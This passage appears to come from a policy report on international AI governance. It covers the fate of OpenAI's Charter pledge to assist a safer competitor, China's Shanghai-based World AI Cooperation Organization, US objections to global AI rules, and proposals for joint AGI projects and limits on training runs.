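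An emergency could still create the political will for a later project, as Chernobyl did for the nuclear conventions, which is why Forethought is working out the details now. Governments could also prepare smaller measures for the first day of an emergency, such as a list of engineers with security clearance, a signed agreement on who owns a joint repair, and a secure computer cluster in a country they all accept.

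### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

A company could also create a joint project by abandoning its own. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to be decided case by case, but gave the example of a competitor that was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

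When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter, which contains the promise, as a description of the principles it would use. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the promise would have to be there to bind the company legally.

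In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive set out new principles without the clause in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He did expect periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. This slightly overstates the change, because the Charter, which contains the clause, was still on OpenAI's website on June 24. In September Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it would keep it.

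The promise is still published, but OpenAI has no known plan for keeping it. OpenAI would be the judge of whether a competitor was close to AGI and sufficiently careful. When several laboratories are almost level, each can believe it will reach AGI first. Even a sincere attempt to keep the promise could conflict with competition law, and with export controls if the other project were abroad. The clause would also be of little use in most emergencies, because it is triggered by a competitor's progress, not by an accident.

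OpenAI has since supported looser forms of cooperation. In June, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow them down when necessary. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company could support both proposals without sharing its research.

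### Shanghai's organisation and Washington's objections

China has meanwhile founded its own international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it on July 16, 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is based in Shanghai, and its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation on AI and make sure the technology develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At the conference in Shanghai that followed, Xi Jinping called for AI development to be "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo,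 DW reported.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). By then the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was not yet fully operating. Its priorities are practical cooperation and helping developing countries build up their own AI capabilities.

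These aims do not commit China to build AGI jointly or to share its laboratories' unpublished research. In an emergency, the organisation could still pass on warnings and repairs to members without a frontier laboratory, and train local engineers to install the repairs. Many members are in this position and will depend on foreign models, often Chinese ones that anyone can download. But the United States, where most of the leading models come from, is not a member.

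On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. According to the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". He may see no contradiction, since two governments can warn each other of accidents without accepting common rules.

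MAGIC and Forethought's project both depend on a worldwide limit on training runs, which is much harder to reconcile with his position. Washington might find Forethought's version easier to accept because the US would control most of the decisions, and Beijing would probably refuse for the same reason. Smaller countries may not have to choose between the two powers. Indonesia is a founding member of the organisation in Shanghai, and Forethought's rules would also let it buy shares in the American-led project.
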